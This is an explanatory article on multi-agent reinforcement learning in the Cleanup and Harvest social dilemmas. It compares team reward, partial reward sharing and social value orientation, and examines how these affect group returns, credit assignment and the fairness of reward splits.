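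Learning from the shared total still doesn't guarantee success. Guo and colleagues also tried value decomposition, which learns to express the team's expected reward as a sum of one term per agent. Groups trained this way ended with 13.71 clean tiles, only a little more than the selfish groups' 9.28.

The selfish agents' score of zero is harder to interpret for the same reason. They may have learned that cleaning isn't worthwhile, or they may have eaten too few apples during training to learn much. Either would produce a final return of zero. Some researchers avoid the problem by starting with agents that already know how to clean.

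### Finding out who caused the apples

Once apples begin to appear, the algorithm still has to learn which actions produced them. Du and colleagues point out that when one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, a single shared reward doesn't show which agent helped. They add that individual rewards are easier to learn from.

The imaginary river shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose its waste has fallen below the threshold and the orchard has 50 empty spots. Clearing one more tile raises the chance of regrowth at each spot by 0.00125, which gives the group an extra 0.0625 apples per step. If the tile would otherwise have stayed dirty for 40 steps, the single beam shot that clears it gains the group 2.5 apples.

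A group that collects 970 apples per episode collects about 39 in 40 steps. If those apples come at random, the total will vary by about 6 from one 40-step stretch to the next, which makes it hard for the learning algorithm to detect the 2.5 apples added by the extra cleaning. It would take about 50 stretches with the extra cleaning and 50 without for the difference in averages to stand out clearly. The seven agents also make 280 moves between them in each stretch, and all seven receive the same reward, even if some of them contributed nothing.

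By comparison, an agent on individual reward that eats an apple gets 1 at that step, and the other six agents' apples don't affect its reward. It can quickly learn to pick apples, but it never receives any reward for cleaning.

Delay makes matters worse. PPO judges an action by an estimate called the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \left[ r_{t+k} + \gamma V(o_{t+k+1}) - V(o_{t+k}) \right].$$

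Here $r$ is the reward, $o$ is what the agent observes, and $V$ is the critic, a learned forecast of future reward. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on actual later rewards rather than the forecast. SocialJax sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, so with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the weight on a later reward is multiplied by 0.9405 for each step of delay. An apple eaten 40 steps after the cleaning has a weight of about 0.09, and one eaten after 100 steps has a weight of about 0.002.

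The rest of the credit has to come through the critic. If it has learned that clean water leads to apples, its forecast rises as soon as an agent clears a tile, and the agent gets credit at once. But the critic first has to learn this from episodes in which cleaning did lead to apples. It also sees only what its agent sees, and an agent working at the river may have little or none of the orchard in view. (A central critic, which receives all the agents' observations, avoids this limitation.)

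The river counts suggest that credit assignment partly explains the modest total of 970. Altruistic SVO groups had slightly fewer clean tiles than team-trained groups (99.08 against 109.54) but collected 441 more apples. If these are averages over the episode, dirty water is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The team-trained agents more likely left ripe apples uneaten or cleaned at the wrong times. The *Clean Up* page lists too much cleaning as a way to fail, since agents at the river aren't picking apples.

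A shared reward gives an agent only a weak reason to go to the orchard when others are already there, because any apple it picks may be one that another agent was about to pick. SVO agents differ because their own apples remain a separate part of the reward they learn from. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and counting the apples each group left unpicked would be a better test.

### Why scores from other versions don't compare

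Team reward looks much less effective in an older experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, trained groups of five in Cleanup on individual reward, on team reward and with several methods that combine the two. Their own method follows the direction that would improve the group's reward but adjusts each update using the agents' individual rewards. Its average return over three training runs was 105.15, about 56% higher than that of the next-best method.

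The second-best method must therefore have had a return of about 67. It was also one of the combined methods, so plain individual reward and plain team reward each had a return no higher than that. The experiment also varied more than the reward, since the selfish agents had separate networks while the team-trained agents shared one.

It would be wrong to conclude that SocialJax's team-trained agents are fourteen times as good at Cleanup. The two experiments used different versions of the game and very different amounts of training:

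| | SocialJax | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 5 |
| Each agent's view | 11 × 11 cells | 15 × 15 cells |
| Training steps | 300 million | 20 million |
| What counts in the return | Apples | Apples, minus 1 per shot fired and 50 per hit received |

The fines alone make the numbers impossible to convert, since a return of 67 could come from 67 apples and no shots, or from 118 apples and a single hit. Training time also matters, because a group that needs luck to discover cleaning has far fewer chances in 20,000 episodes than in 300,000. The baseline differs too. Li and colleagues report an equality score of 0.841 for their selfish groups, and that score is undefined when the average reward is zero, so these groups' average reward was not exactly zero.

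Guo and colleagues decline to compare their SocialJax returns with the published Melting Pot results, even though the games are closely related. Melting Pot agents see an 88-by-88-pixel image, while SocialJax agents see a grid of numbers, so the two need different networks. DeepMind also never released the code for the learning algorithms that produced the Melting Pot scores.

Some games called Cleanup share little more than the name. *Module moog_demos.example_configs.cleanup* documents a game in which agents clean fountains to ripen fruit. Eating a ripe fruit spoils it and poisons a fountain, so agents have to go back and clean again. Some can still free-ride by waiting near the fruit while others clean. But there is no threshold, and a single agent can clean a fountain, walk down to the fruit and collect its reward. A selfish learner could discover this, so it wouldn't face the exploration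 problem that leaves selfish groups in SocialJax with nothing.

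## Which training choices make the gain larger, smaller or absent?

The best amount of reward sharing depends on the game. In SocialJax's Cleanup, seven agents collect 970 apples with full team reward, but 1,780 when each agent's reward counts the others' apples at half the value of its own. On the open Harvest map, switching from full team reward to this half weighting lowers the harvest from 420 apples to 283.

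### How much reward to share

These in-between groups use reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The exchange ratio is what another agent's apple is worth to an agent, compared with one of its own:

$$\rho = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}.$$

It is 0 under individual reward and 1 under team reward. Guo and colleagues trained groups at three ratios in between and reported these returns, with standard deviations:

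| Exchange ratio | Share kept ($s$) | Harvest, Open | Harvest, Closed | Harvest, Partnership | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual) | 1 | 67 ± 0 | 71 ± 1 | 69 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 70 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 136 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 283 ± 42 | 311 ± 30 | 292 ± 17 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 393 ± 21 | 323 ± 18 | 328 ± 14 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 (team) | 0.14 | 420 ± 35 | 338 ± 29 | 342 ± 17 | 970 ± 90 |

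The inequality for Harvest extends to partial sharing. If an act gains an agent $b$ apples and loses the group $L$ later apples, spread evenly, it changes $U_i$ by $sb - L/n$. The agent therefore gains from the act whenever $L < nsb$. With seven agents and $b = 1$, the agent gains if the group loses fewer than 7 later apples at ratio 0, 2.8 at 0.25, 1.75 at 0.5, 1.27 at 0.75 and 1 under full sharing.

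In the five-cell patch worked through earlier, eating the third or second apple loses the group about 2 later apples, after discounting. An agent at ratio 0.25 should therefore still strip the patch, while an agent at 0.5 should spare it. On the open map, the return jumps from 70 to 283 between those two ratios. This agreement with the example is partly luck, since real patches vary in size. But the example shows why a little sharing can have no effect in Harvest, and why some harmful picking stays worthwhile for agents with any remaining self-interest.

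Returns rise sooner on the two maps with rooms. Fewer agents may use each patch there, so each bears more of the loss. If three agents split the loss, the limit at ratio 0.25 falls from 2.8 to 2.0, close to the loss in the small patch. Consistent with this, returns at that ratio have risen part of the way.

For each game, Guo and colleagues picked the smallest ratio that reached 95% of the best return. That ratio was 0.75 on Closed and Partnership and 1, or full sharing, on Open. But the return on Open at 0.75 was 393, only six apples below the cut-off of 399, and that gap is much smaller than either standard deviation. Groups with the best partial ratio, presumably 0.75, also left more apples standing on Open than fully sharing groups did (28.57 against 23.68), whereas greedier picking would leave fewer. The evidence for sharing a lot in Harvest is strong, but raising the ratio from 0.75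 to 1 may make no difference.

In Cleanup, incentives alone would also favour full sharing. An agent that gives up $c$ to create a shared benefit $B$ gains when $B > nsc$, so an agent that keeps more of its reward turns down some cleaning that would help the group. Yet even the groups at ratio 0.25 collected 290 more apples than the fully sharing ones, about three times the standard deviation of either. (The peak at 0.5 is less certain, because the results at 0.5 and 0.75 vary so much.)

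The extra apples more likely come from better picking than from a cleaner river, since groups with the best exchange ratio had 106.71 clean tiles and groups on team reward had 109.54. Guo and colleagues suggest that some individual reward eases credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action earned what.

A rough model shows how that could work. Suppose that all seven agents collect apples at random and at the same average rate. An agent has to detect the effect of its own action against the random variation in the reward it receives. Dividing the size of the effect by that variation gives the strength of the signal, here compared with team reward:

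| Exchange ratio | Signal from picking an apple | Signal from cleaning that grows an apple for a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 2.26 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from full sharing to a ratio of 0.5 strengthens the signal from picking by 67% and weakens the signal from cleaning by only 4%. The agent receives less reward for the apples its cleaning gives to others, but the other agents' random successes also add less noise to its reward.

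The same thing happens in Harvest, but it doesn't help there because selfish agents already pick apples very well, and the hard part is learning to leave them. In Cleanup, picking doesn't slow regrowth, so picking more eagerly doesn't hurt the group unless it draws too many agents away from the river.

The return from SVO, which also keeps some individual reward, depended heavily on the target angle in Cleanup. It was 1,411 at 90 degrees, 1,060 at 67.5 and 51 at 45.

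Comparing SVO with reward exchange in other games needs care, because the two tables of results have different selfish baselines. In a mushroom-gathering game, agents on individual reward returned 232, while agents with an SVO target of 0 degrees returned 6. In a mining game, the returns were 446 and 210. A target of 0 degrees differs from individual reward because it still penalises an agent when the others earn something. In Cleanup, both baselines are practically zero.

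### How little sharing is enough

Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level, $s^*$, as the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while still doing better by cooperating, whatever the others do. It lies between $1/n$, which is team reward, and 1, where agents keep everything.

In the simple Harvest model, $s^*$ is $L/(nb)$. If the group loses two later apples for each one eaten, seven agents can each keep up to 2/7 (about 0.29) of their reward.

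Cooperation can also be partial. Willis and colleagues give the example of a public fund that multiplies each player's contribution by $k_1$ up to a certain amount and by a smaller number, $k_2$, beyond it. Players contribute up to that amount once $s$ is below $k_1/n$, and contribute the rest only once $s$ is below $k_2/n$. With seven players and multipliers of 4 and 2, those thresholds are 0.57 and 0.29. A group can therefore improve in several steps as its members share more, much as the Harvest returns do in SocialJax.

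Nobody can calculate $s^*$ directly for a game as complicated as Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with one agent and added others until there were seven, all on individual reward. Then, in nine steps, they lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept. At the first step, an agent valued its own apple 20 times as much as another agent's, and by the last it valued them equally. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 timesteps, and they ran the whole sequence with five seeds.

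This order makes the test deliberately hard, because the agents begin the sharing stages with selfish habits. If they still become cooperative, selfish behaviour probably isn't stable at that level of sharing. Increasing the group size gradually also gives agents time to learn the game before they have to deal with six others.

For Cleanup, Willis and colleagues first had to train on a single-player version. They capped pollution there at 40%, so that any cleaning would make some apples grow, then tuned the learning settings and used the best policy as the starting point for the group. Their selfish agents therefore started out able to clean. In one recording, three of the seven agents clean at the start of the episode, leave when apples appear and return to cleaning once the apples stop growing.

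This largely removes the problem of discovering that cleaning works, a problem that may explain why SocialJax's selfish groups collect nothing. Reward exchange still increased the total, which suggests that incentives matter even when agents have learned to clean.

To find the level, they took the share with the highest average return and used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, to see which other shares did worse. They counted a share as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall.

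| Share kept ($s$) | Harvest return | Harvest p-value | Cleanup return | Cleanup p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 ± 231 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 0.01 | 3,646 ± 416 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | best | 4,173 ± 374 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 0.17 | 4,613 ± 439 | best |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 0.27 | 4,289 ± 674 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | – | – | 4,313 ± 504 | 0.17 |

They conclude that the level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. The Harvest result is clear. At a share of 0.33 the standard deviation is 171, probably because some runs had recovered and others hadn't, and at 0.29 all five had recovered. The Cleanup result depends on the cut-off. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, a share of 0.29 would no longer count as worse, so both games would have the same level. Five seeds are too few to establish that Cleanup needs more sharing than Harvest.

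These shares correspond to exchange ratios of about 0.4 in Harvest and 0.5 in Cleanup. In SocialJax, 0.5 was also the best ratio in Cleanup. The Harvest figure fits less well, because SocialJax's groups on the open map reached only two-thirds of their best return at 0.5. The experiments differ in map, episode length and training sequence, and Willis and colleagues' networks have a memory. Any of these differences could explain the Harvest mismatch.

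The agents' starting point also matters. In a separate check, Willis and colleagues put together seven agents that had only ever played alone, skipping the gradual sequence. These agents still failed to cooperate on individual reward, but they learned to cooperate, more slowly, when the share was slightly above the estimated level. That level is therefore a cautious estimate of how much sharing it takes to break selfish habits, and agents without those habits may need less.

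In that check, groups at the self-interest level did best in both games, ahead of groups on team reward. In the main Cleanup runs, training became unstable in one of the five seeds when agents kept very little of their own reward. Like Guo and colleagues, Willis and colleagues suggest that individual reward reduces credit assignment problems and laziness.

In one example from Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven agents trained on team reward. Because the seven shared their reward, all of them would have earned more if one had used the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. The learning algorithm didn't find that arrangement.

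### When a better baseline removes the gain

Willis and colleagues tested a third game, Externality Mushrooms, in which sharing rewards brought no improvement. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which give a larger total reward, divided among everyone. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms, because the others then find and eat more of them too.

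Selfish agents learned to eat green mushrooms when the group grew gradually from one player. With few players, each gets a larger part of the shared reward from a green mushroom, so its value is easier to discover. Agents that started in a full group ate almost only red mushrooms, and all of them ended up with less reward.

Guo and colleagues did find a gain in their own version of the mushroom game, from 232 under individual reward to 398 under team reward, without the gradual training sequence. The versions differ, so the comparison is loose, but a gain from team reward can arise simply because the selfish agents failed to learn what was in their own interest. This explanation is less likely in Harvest, where Willis and colleagues' selfish groups of seven collapsed even after the gradual sequence.

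### How many agents play

Larger groups leave more harmful acts for team reward to prevent, because a selfish agent's limit rises with group size. In Willis and colleagues' Harvest, collapse occurred only with five or more agents, so team reward would have had none to prevent in smaller groups.

*Balancing of personal and group goals for agents using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhabinets, 2022) found smaller gains with three agents than SocialJax did with seven. After 80 million steps in Harvest, the total was 206 with individual reward and 296 with team reward (44% more), although Zhabinets had halved the regrowth rate so that three agents would have to restrain themselves. In Cleanup, team reward raised the total from 526 to 901 (71%), and the individual-reward figure was the best of three very different runs. Group size is probably one reason for the smaller gains, but the games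 and learning settings also differ from SocialJax's.

Larger groups also make team reward harder to learn from. In the rough model above, the signal from picking one apple shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so it is about a third weaker with seven agents than with three. In a large enough group, this could outweigh the better incentives. SocialJax can run 20 agents at once, but Guo and colleagues ran that many only to measure the software's speed, with agents moving at random.

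### Central critics, value decomposition and shared networks

The agents described so far learn independently. Guo and colleagues also tried MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), which uses a central critic during training, but each agent still chooses its moves from its own view.

MAPPO did well in Cleanup, where its groups had 134 clean tiles, more than any other method in the comparison and about a fifth more than independent learners on team reward. It had no such advantage in Harvest. On the Partnership map, it collected less than the independent learners and its training was less stable. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information the critic has to learn from, which is seven views instead of one.

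The critic doesn't change which behaviour is rewarded. In the printed settings, MAPPO agents receive team reward, which gives them their incentive to cooperate. MAPPO also uses smaller batches than the independent learners, updating its networks after 400 game steps rather than 256,000, and this could explain some of the difference in results.

Value decomposition networks, or VDN, approach credit assignment by writing the team's expected reward as a sum,

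$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(o_i, a_i),$$

where each term depends on only one agent's observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$. Each agent can then choose the action that makes its own term largest. In Harvest this worked fairly well. VDN groups collected more than selfish ones on all three maps and left between 21 and 27 apples standing.

VDN hardly cleaned at all in Cleanup. Its sum suits the game poorly because it has to give each cleaner a fixed value, regardless of how many others are cleaning. Early in training, three agents are rarely at the river together, so the value that best fits experience is close to zero. The agents then have no reason to clean, and they never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Guo and colleagues also attribute VDN's results in the harder games to the sum, though VDN differs from PPO in other ways, including how it explores.

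A group can collect less when one network controls all its agents. Zhabinets tested a single network that received all three agents' views and chose all their moves. On team reward it learned steadily, but it collected less than three separate learners in both games: 612 against 901 in Cleanup and 275 against 296 in Harvest. In Cleanup, it sent two agents to clean the river and left one to eat apples. This worked well early on, when the agents cleaned badly, but the network kept the same arrangement after they had improved.

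Parameter sharing made little difference to SocialJax's learning curves, which is slightly surprising. When agents share a network, a lucky discovery by one immediately changes how all seven behave, while agents with separate networks must each make the discovery themselves. But separate networks also let agents settle into different jobs, which is why Willis and colleagues used them. The two effects may cancel out in the group's total, or both may be small.

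### What the settings were tuned for

A learning algorithm has many settings, such as how far it changes the policy at each update. Researchers usually try several values and keep whichever gives the best result, but in a social dilemma they first have to decide how to judge which result is best.

Choosing training settings by collective return may favour selfish agents that learn badly, because clumsy pickers leave more apples to regrow in Harvest. In Zhabinets's training curves, the selfish group's return peaked at 424 early in training and fell to 206 as the agents became faster at picking, while the team-trained group's return peaked at 454 and fell to 296. Team reward is therefore ahead by 44% at the end of training, but by only 7% if each group is judged at its peak. Settings that slow learning would have much the same effect as stopping training early.

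Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning on single-player versions, where an agent's reward and the group's are the same. The selfish baseline then consists of agents that are good at the game. But settings that suit one agent may not suit seven learning from a noisy shared reward, so this method could understate how well team reward works.

Selecting the best result also favors methods with an adjustable setting. Reward exchange had this advantage over team reward, as SVO did, because there were three ratios to choose from. When results vary as much as they do in Cleanup, the highest of several averages tends to be partly due to luck. The exact figure of 1,780 is therefore somewhat doubtful, but the advantage of partial sharing doesn't depend on that figure, since all three ratios beat team reward.

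### Who can see the others' rewards

Team reward, reward exchange and SVO all require knowing how much the other agents earned, which a selfish learner doesn't need to know. One objection is that this information is available only when a single designer controls the training of every agent. Agents with different owners may have no way to read each other's rewards, and an owner who benefits from the sharing has a reason to underreport what its agent earned.

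The designer controls everything in Harvest and Cleanup. The software records every apple, and adding up the rewards takes one line of code. The agents need the total only during training. Afterwards, each acts on its own view of the grid, so the policies would still work if nobody measured the rewards again. The need for this control limits where else the method could apply, but it doesn't cast doubt on the gains in the games.

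Separate owners could still make actual payments to each other. Willis and colleagues treat reward exchange as a contract agreed in advance, such as one in which fishing nations exchange a fixed part of their profits. A single percentage is much simpler than a price for every possible action, but it still requires accounts that all sides can trust, and the amounts would be large. At the levels Willis and colleagues estimate for seven agents, each party would hand over between two-thirds and three-quarters of its earnings, although parties with equal earnings would get the same amount back. Agents could instead estimate the others' rewards from what they observe, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents do.

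### When nobody can see the helpful act

Even with perfect access to the group's reward, agents may not learn which acts earned it. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small game called the Manitokan task to test this. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1.0 if both doors are open. To get the larger reward, the agent that opens its door first has to drop the key for the other. The game is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find.

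The task is hard because each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there or never picked it up. The task isn't a social dilemma, because an agent with an open door loses nothing by dropping the key.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine kinds of learner, including independent PPO, MAPPO and VDN, with ten seeds each. After training, all of them opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Independent PPO and MAPPO learned to open their own doors but rarely achieved the shared goal. VDN and similar methods stopped dropping the key and often failed to open even one door. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

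Plain policy-gradient agents, which use a simpler relative of PPO, began to open both doors much more often than chance when each agent also received a record of its own last action. With that record and a memory, an agent could connect dropping the key with the reward that came later. The other learners, including MAPPO, still failed when given the same information. The successful agents' results varied a great deal between runs until Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the learning rule to account for how the shared reward changes as agents learn.

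A supplement, which peer reviewers may not have checked, also reports training the successful type of agent on each part of the reward separately. With only the reward for an agent's own door, the pair never learned to open both doors. With only the shared reward, they sometimes did, but much less often than with both rewards. The individual reward probably helps by teaching the early steps, since an agent that can't yet use the key gains nothing from receiving it. Partial sharing may help in Cleanup for a similar reason, since agents have to be good at picking apples before a clean river is worth much to the group.

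Cleanup is also easier to learn in other ways. An agent at the river can see the waste disappear when it fires, and once the river's waste is below the threshold, each tile it clears makes apples grow a little faster. In the Manitokan task, the shared reward comes all at once or not at all. PPO's failure there may also depend on its settings. SocialJax's independent PPO agents, which did learn to clean, trained for about six times as many steps with a learning rate 50 times as high.

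## Who receives the extra reward?

A group trained on team reward can collect five times as many apples as a selfish group while some of its members collect none. Team reward depends only on the total number of apples eaten, not on who ate them, so any two outcomes with the same total give every agent the same reward. Whether the extra apples reach everyone depends on factors such as the map layout, chance events in training and whether the agents share a network.

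### What the sum leaves out

If one agent collects $x$ fewer apples and another collects $x$ more, the total stays the same, so training on the team's total does not favor either split.

Team reward depends only on the total number of apples collected, so it favours an uneven split only when that split produces a larger total. This can happen in Cleanup because walking between the river and the orchard takes time. Suppose five agents could collect 50 apples by taking turns at the river, or 52 if three of them stayed there and the other two ate 26 each. All five would then receive a higher team reward with permanent cleaners, including the three that ate nothing.

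With partial sharing, an agent's own apples still count for more than other agents' apples. This gives a cleaner some reason to return to the orchard, but it gives an eater the same reason to stay there. A more even split does not increase the group's total reward.

Agents that share a network and start each episode in random places earn similar average returns over many episodes, but their returns within a single episode can still be very unequal.

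The totals that Guo and colleagues report for SocialJax don't show who receives the extra reward. On the open Harvest map, a team-trained group would also total 420 apples if one agent ate about 363 and the other six ate fewer than ten each, as they would have in a selfish group.

### Measuring the split

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which compares every agent's return with every other's. For $n$ agents with returns $R_1, \dots, R_n$ that add up to $T$, it is

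$$G = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|.$$

The equality score is $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient. For example, if five agents have returns of 25, 25, 0, 0 and 0, each of the first two is 25 apples ahead of each of the other three, which makes six gaps. The formula counts each pair of agents once, so the gaps add up to 6 × 25 = 150. Dividing by $nT$, which is 5 × 50 = 250, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.6 and an equality score of 0.4.

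The median return is the return of the middle agent when they are ranked from lowest to highest. Nash welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a geometric mean: it multiplies the returns together instead of adding them. A plain geometric mean is zero as soon as one agent gets nothing, so it can't distinguish one empty-handed agent from four. Adding 1 to each return before multiplying, and taking it off again at the end, avoids this:

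$$W = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + R_i)\right)^{1/n} - 1.$$

The total is the only one of these measures that can't tell the uneven group from one in which everybody eats ten apples:

| Measure | Returns of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Returns of 25, 25, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 50 |
| Equality score | 1 | 0.4 |
| Median return | 10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 2.7 |

If $k$ of $n$ agents share all the reward equally and the rest get nothing, the equality score is $k/n$. For example, a group of five in which two agents eat equal amounts and the others eat nothing scores 0.4. The score does not depend on the total reward, so a group whose members eat one apple each gets a perfect 1.

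The median can be high even when some agents get nothing. With returns of 17, 17, 16, 0 and 0, it is 16, which is higher than the median of an even split. Nash welfare drops to 4.6 in that case, but its exact value depends on the constant added to each return. Adding 10 instead of 1 raises the score of the group with two eaters from 2.7 to 6.5.

None of these measures works well when agents can be fined. An agent that loses 50 points to a beam can end an episode with a negative score, and the Gini formula gives meaningless results when the total is near zero or negative.

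Chance also produces some inequality. If each apple went to one of five agents at random, the average equality score would be about 0.95 for 500 apples, 0.86 for 50 apples and 0.57 for five apples. A group that collects very few apples can therefore get a low equality score by chance alone.

Measured equality also depends on whether researchers average each agent's rewards across episodes before calculating equality, or calculate it for each episode and then average the results. If two agents take turns eating all the apples, one episode each, the first method shows perfect equality and the second shows the greatest possible inequality.

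### High totals with empty-handed agents

Jaques and colleagues found a clear case of exclusion in Cleanup, among groups of five they trained to value the others' rewards as well as their own. They tried weights from 0 to 2 on the others' rewards, and 0.85, which is close to team reward, gave the highest total in both games.

In every team-reward Cleanup run by Jaques and colleagues with a total above 20, at least one of the five agents finished without a positive return. Ordinary selfish learners reached a total of 89 in the same version of the game, so this was true even of groups that did only a quarter as well. The researchers conclude that these groups settle into a solution in which some agents never receive any reward.

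Their choice of training settings may have added to the problem. They searched for the settings with the highest collective reward, which, like the training signal, doesn't depend on how the reward is split. But they found no exceptions to the exclusion in any of the settings they searched, so it wasn't peculiar to the ones they chose.

Fines could also produce a return of zero or less, and selfish groups can leave a cleaner with nothing too, so the result doesn't show that sharing the reward caused the exclusion.

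### Populations of altruists

In a larger study, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) measured the split directly. They trained populations of thirty agents and drew five for each episode, so an agent's partners kept changing. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch never regrows once its last apple is taken.

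McKee and colleagues trained agents with SVO, which penalizes an agent for missing a target split. In each game, they trained four uniform populations with every agent at 0 degrees (selfish), four at 45 degrees (equal shares) and four at 90 degrees (altruistic). They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, in which the agents' targets varied around an average between 15 and 75 degrees.

The table gives the average results for the uniform populations and for the two most altruistic kinds of mixed population. The "weighted" columns show the total multiplied by the equality score, a calculation Jaques and colleagues used for their own groups.

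| Population | HarvestPatch total | Equality | Weighted | Cleanup total | Equality | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | 529 | −10 | 0.16 | – |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 646 | 1 | 0.54 | – |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 450 | 564 | 0.41 | 231 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 783 | 319 | 0.64 | 204 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 888 | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,686 |

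In HarvestPatch, altruistic populations collected more than two and a half times as much as selfish ones, but their equality score was only 0.29. By the $k/n$ rule, this is as uneven as if about nine of the 30 agents had split all the reward equally and the other 21 had received nothing.

If we divide the weighted total by the number of agents, we get the average *lower* return when we draw two agents at random, allowing the same agent to be drawn twice. By this measure, the altruists in HarvestPatch did worse than the selfish agents, because a random pair of altruists would usually include one that got very little.

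The typical altruist may even have been worse off than the typical selfish agent. McKee and colleagues report that the median return in HarvestPatch averaged 15.8 across the uniform populations and 27.8 across the mixed ones. Those medians are about what we would expect if the totals in the table cover all thirty agents. In that case, selfish agents averaged about 20 each and equal-shares agents about 22. Rewards were nearly equal within both of these kinds of population, so their medians were probably close to those averages. The altruists' median must then have been around 6 to bring the average down to 15.8. This estimate is rough, but it fits the altruists' equality score of 0.29.

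In Cleanup, the mixed populations with an average of 75 degrees collected more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more evenly. The median return was again higher across the mixed populations than across the uniform ones (14.4 against 4.2). The low equality score of Cleanup's selfish populations means little because their total was below zero.

### Why altruists split so unevenly

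McKee and colleagues explain the altruists' inequality as a variant of the lazy agent problem. The altruists can't all earn less than the others, so most specialise in helping and a few end up eating what the rest provide.

The SVO penalty encourages this kind of split because the combined penalty falls as the split becomes more uneven. Suppose five altruists, each with a target angle of 90 degrees, collect 50 apples. If they share the apples evenly, each has an angle of 45 degrees and misses its target by 45, for a total of 225. If two agents eat 25 apples each, they miss by about 76 degrees each and the other three hit the target exactly, for a total of 152. If one agent eats all 50, only that agent misses, for a total of 90.

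Team reward would be the same for all three outcomes. McKee and colleagues' altruists therefore learned from a signal that is higher when the split is lopsided, while team-trained agents learn from one that doesn't depend on the split. The experiment shows that a group can have a high total and extreme inequality, but it is only indirect evidence that summed reward produces that inequality.

The advantage of the mixed populations is also hard to attribute to diversity. The best ones had an average target of 75 degrees, which no uniform population had, so they differed from the uniform altruists in having a less extreme average as well as more variety. McKee and colleagues did train both kinds of population with an average target of 45 degrees. In that comparison, the mixed populations collected slightly more in HarvestPatch (764 against 666), and both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup.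 Among the mixed populations with high average targets in HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median, but the researchers found no significant effect of that kind in Cleanup.

McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population in each game, with an average target of 75 degrees. Even in these more equal populations, agents with higher targets tended to earn less relative to the others in their episodes. By assigning the targets, the designer had partly determined which agents would earn less.

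### A direct test with two agents

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* compares individual reward with true team reward (the mean of both agents' rewards) and reports equality scores for each. The paper is dated 2026, but its experiments are probably older because it carries a conference reference from 2022.

The paper's Gini formula divides by $n-1$ instead of the usual $n$. With two agents, the equality score is therefore 0 when one gets everything, rather than 0.5, and the richer agent's share of the total is one minus half the score. The last two columns below use this rule to estimate what each agent collected in a 1,000-step episode.

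| Game and training | Total | Equality | Richer agent | Poorer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, individual reward | 490 | 0.99 | 247 | 243 |
| Harvest, team reward | 580 | 0.88 | 325 | 255 |
| Harvest, paper's own method | 720 | 0.96 | 374 | 346 |
| Cleanup, individual reward | 120 | 0.34 | 100 | 20 |
| Cleanup, team reward | 180 | 0.06 | 175 | 5 |
| Cleanup, paper's own method | 310 | 0.77 | 191 | 119 |

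In Harvest, team reward lowered the equality score, but both agents collected more apples. The poorer agent collected about 255, compared with about 243 under individual reward. Ranking the pairs by equality alone would therefore put individual reward first, even though both agents had less. The poorer agent's gain is small, though, and the Harvest comparison seems to rest on a single seed.

In Cleanup, the total reward rose by half, and the entire increase went to the agent that already had most of the reward. The poorer agent's return fell from about 20 to about 5. These figures are approximate because they are averages over ten runs, but the drop in equality from 0.34 to 0.06 is large compared with the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10).

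One agent did nearly all the cleaning under both kinds of reward. A selfish agent cleans only if it gets to eat some of the resulting apples, so under individual reward the cleaner collects at least some reward itself. Under team reward, the cleaner's training signal rises even if its partner eats every apple, so the cleaner no longer needs to go to the orchard. This would explain why the poorer agent lost out in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where neither agent has to leave the apples to keep them growing.

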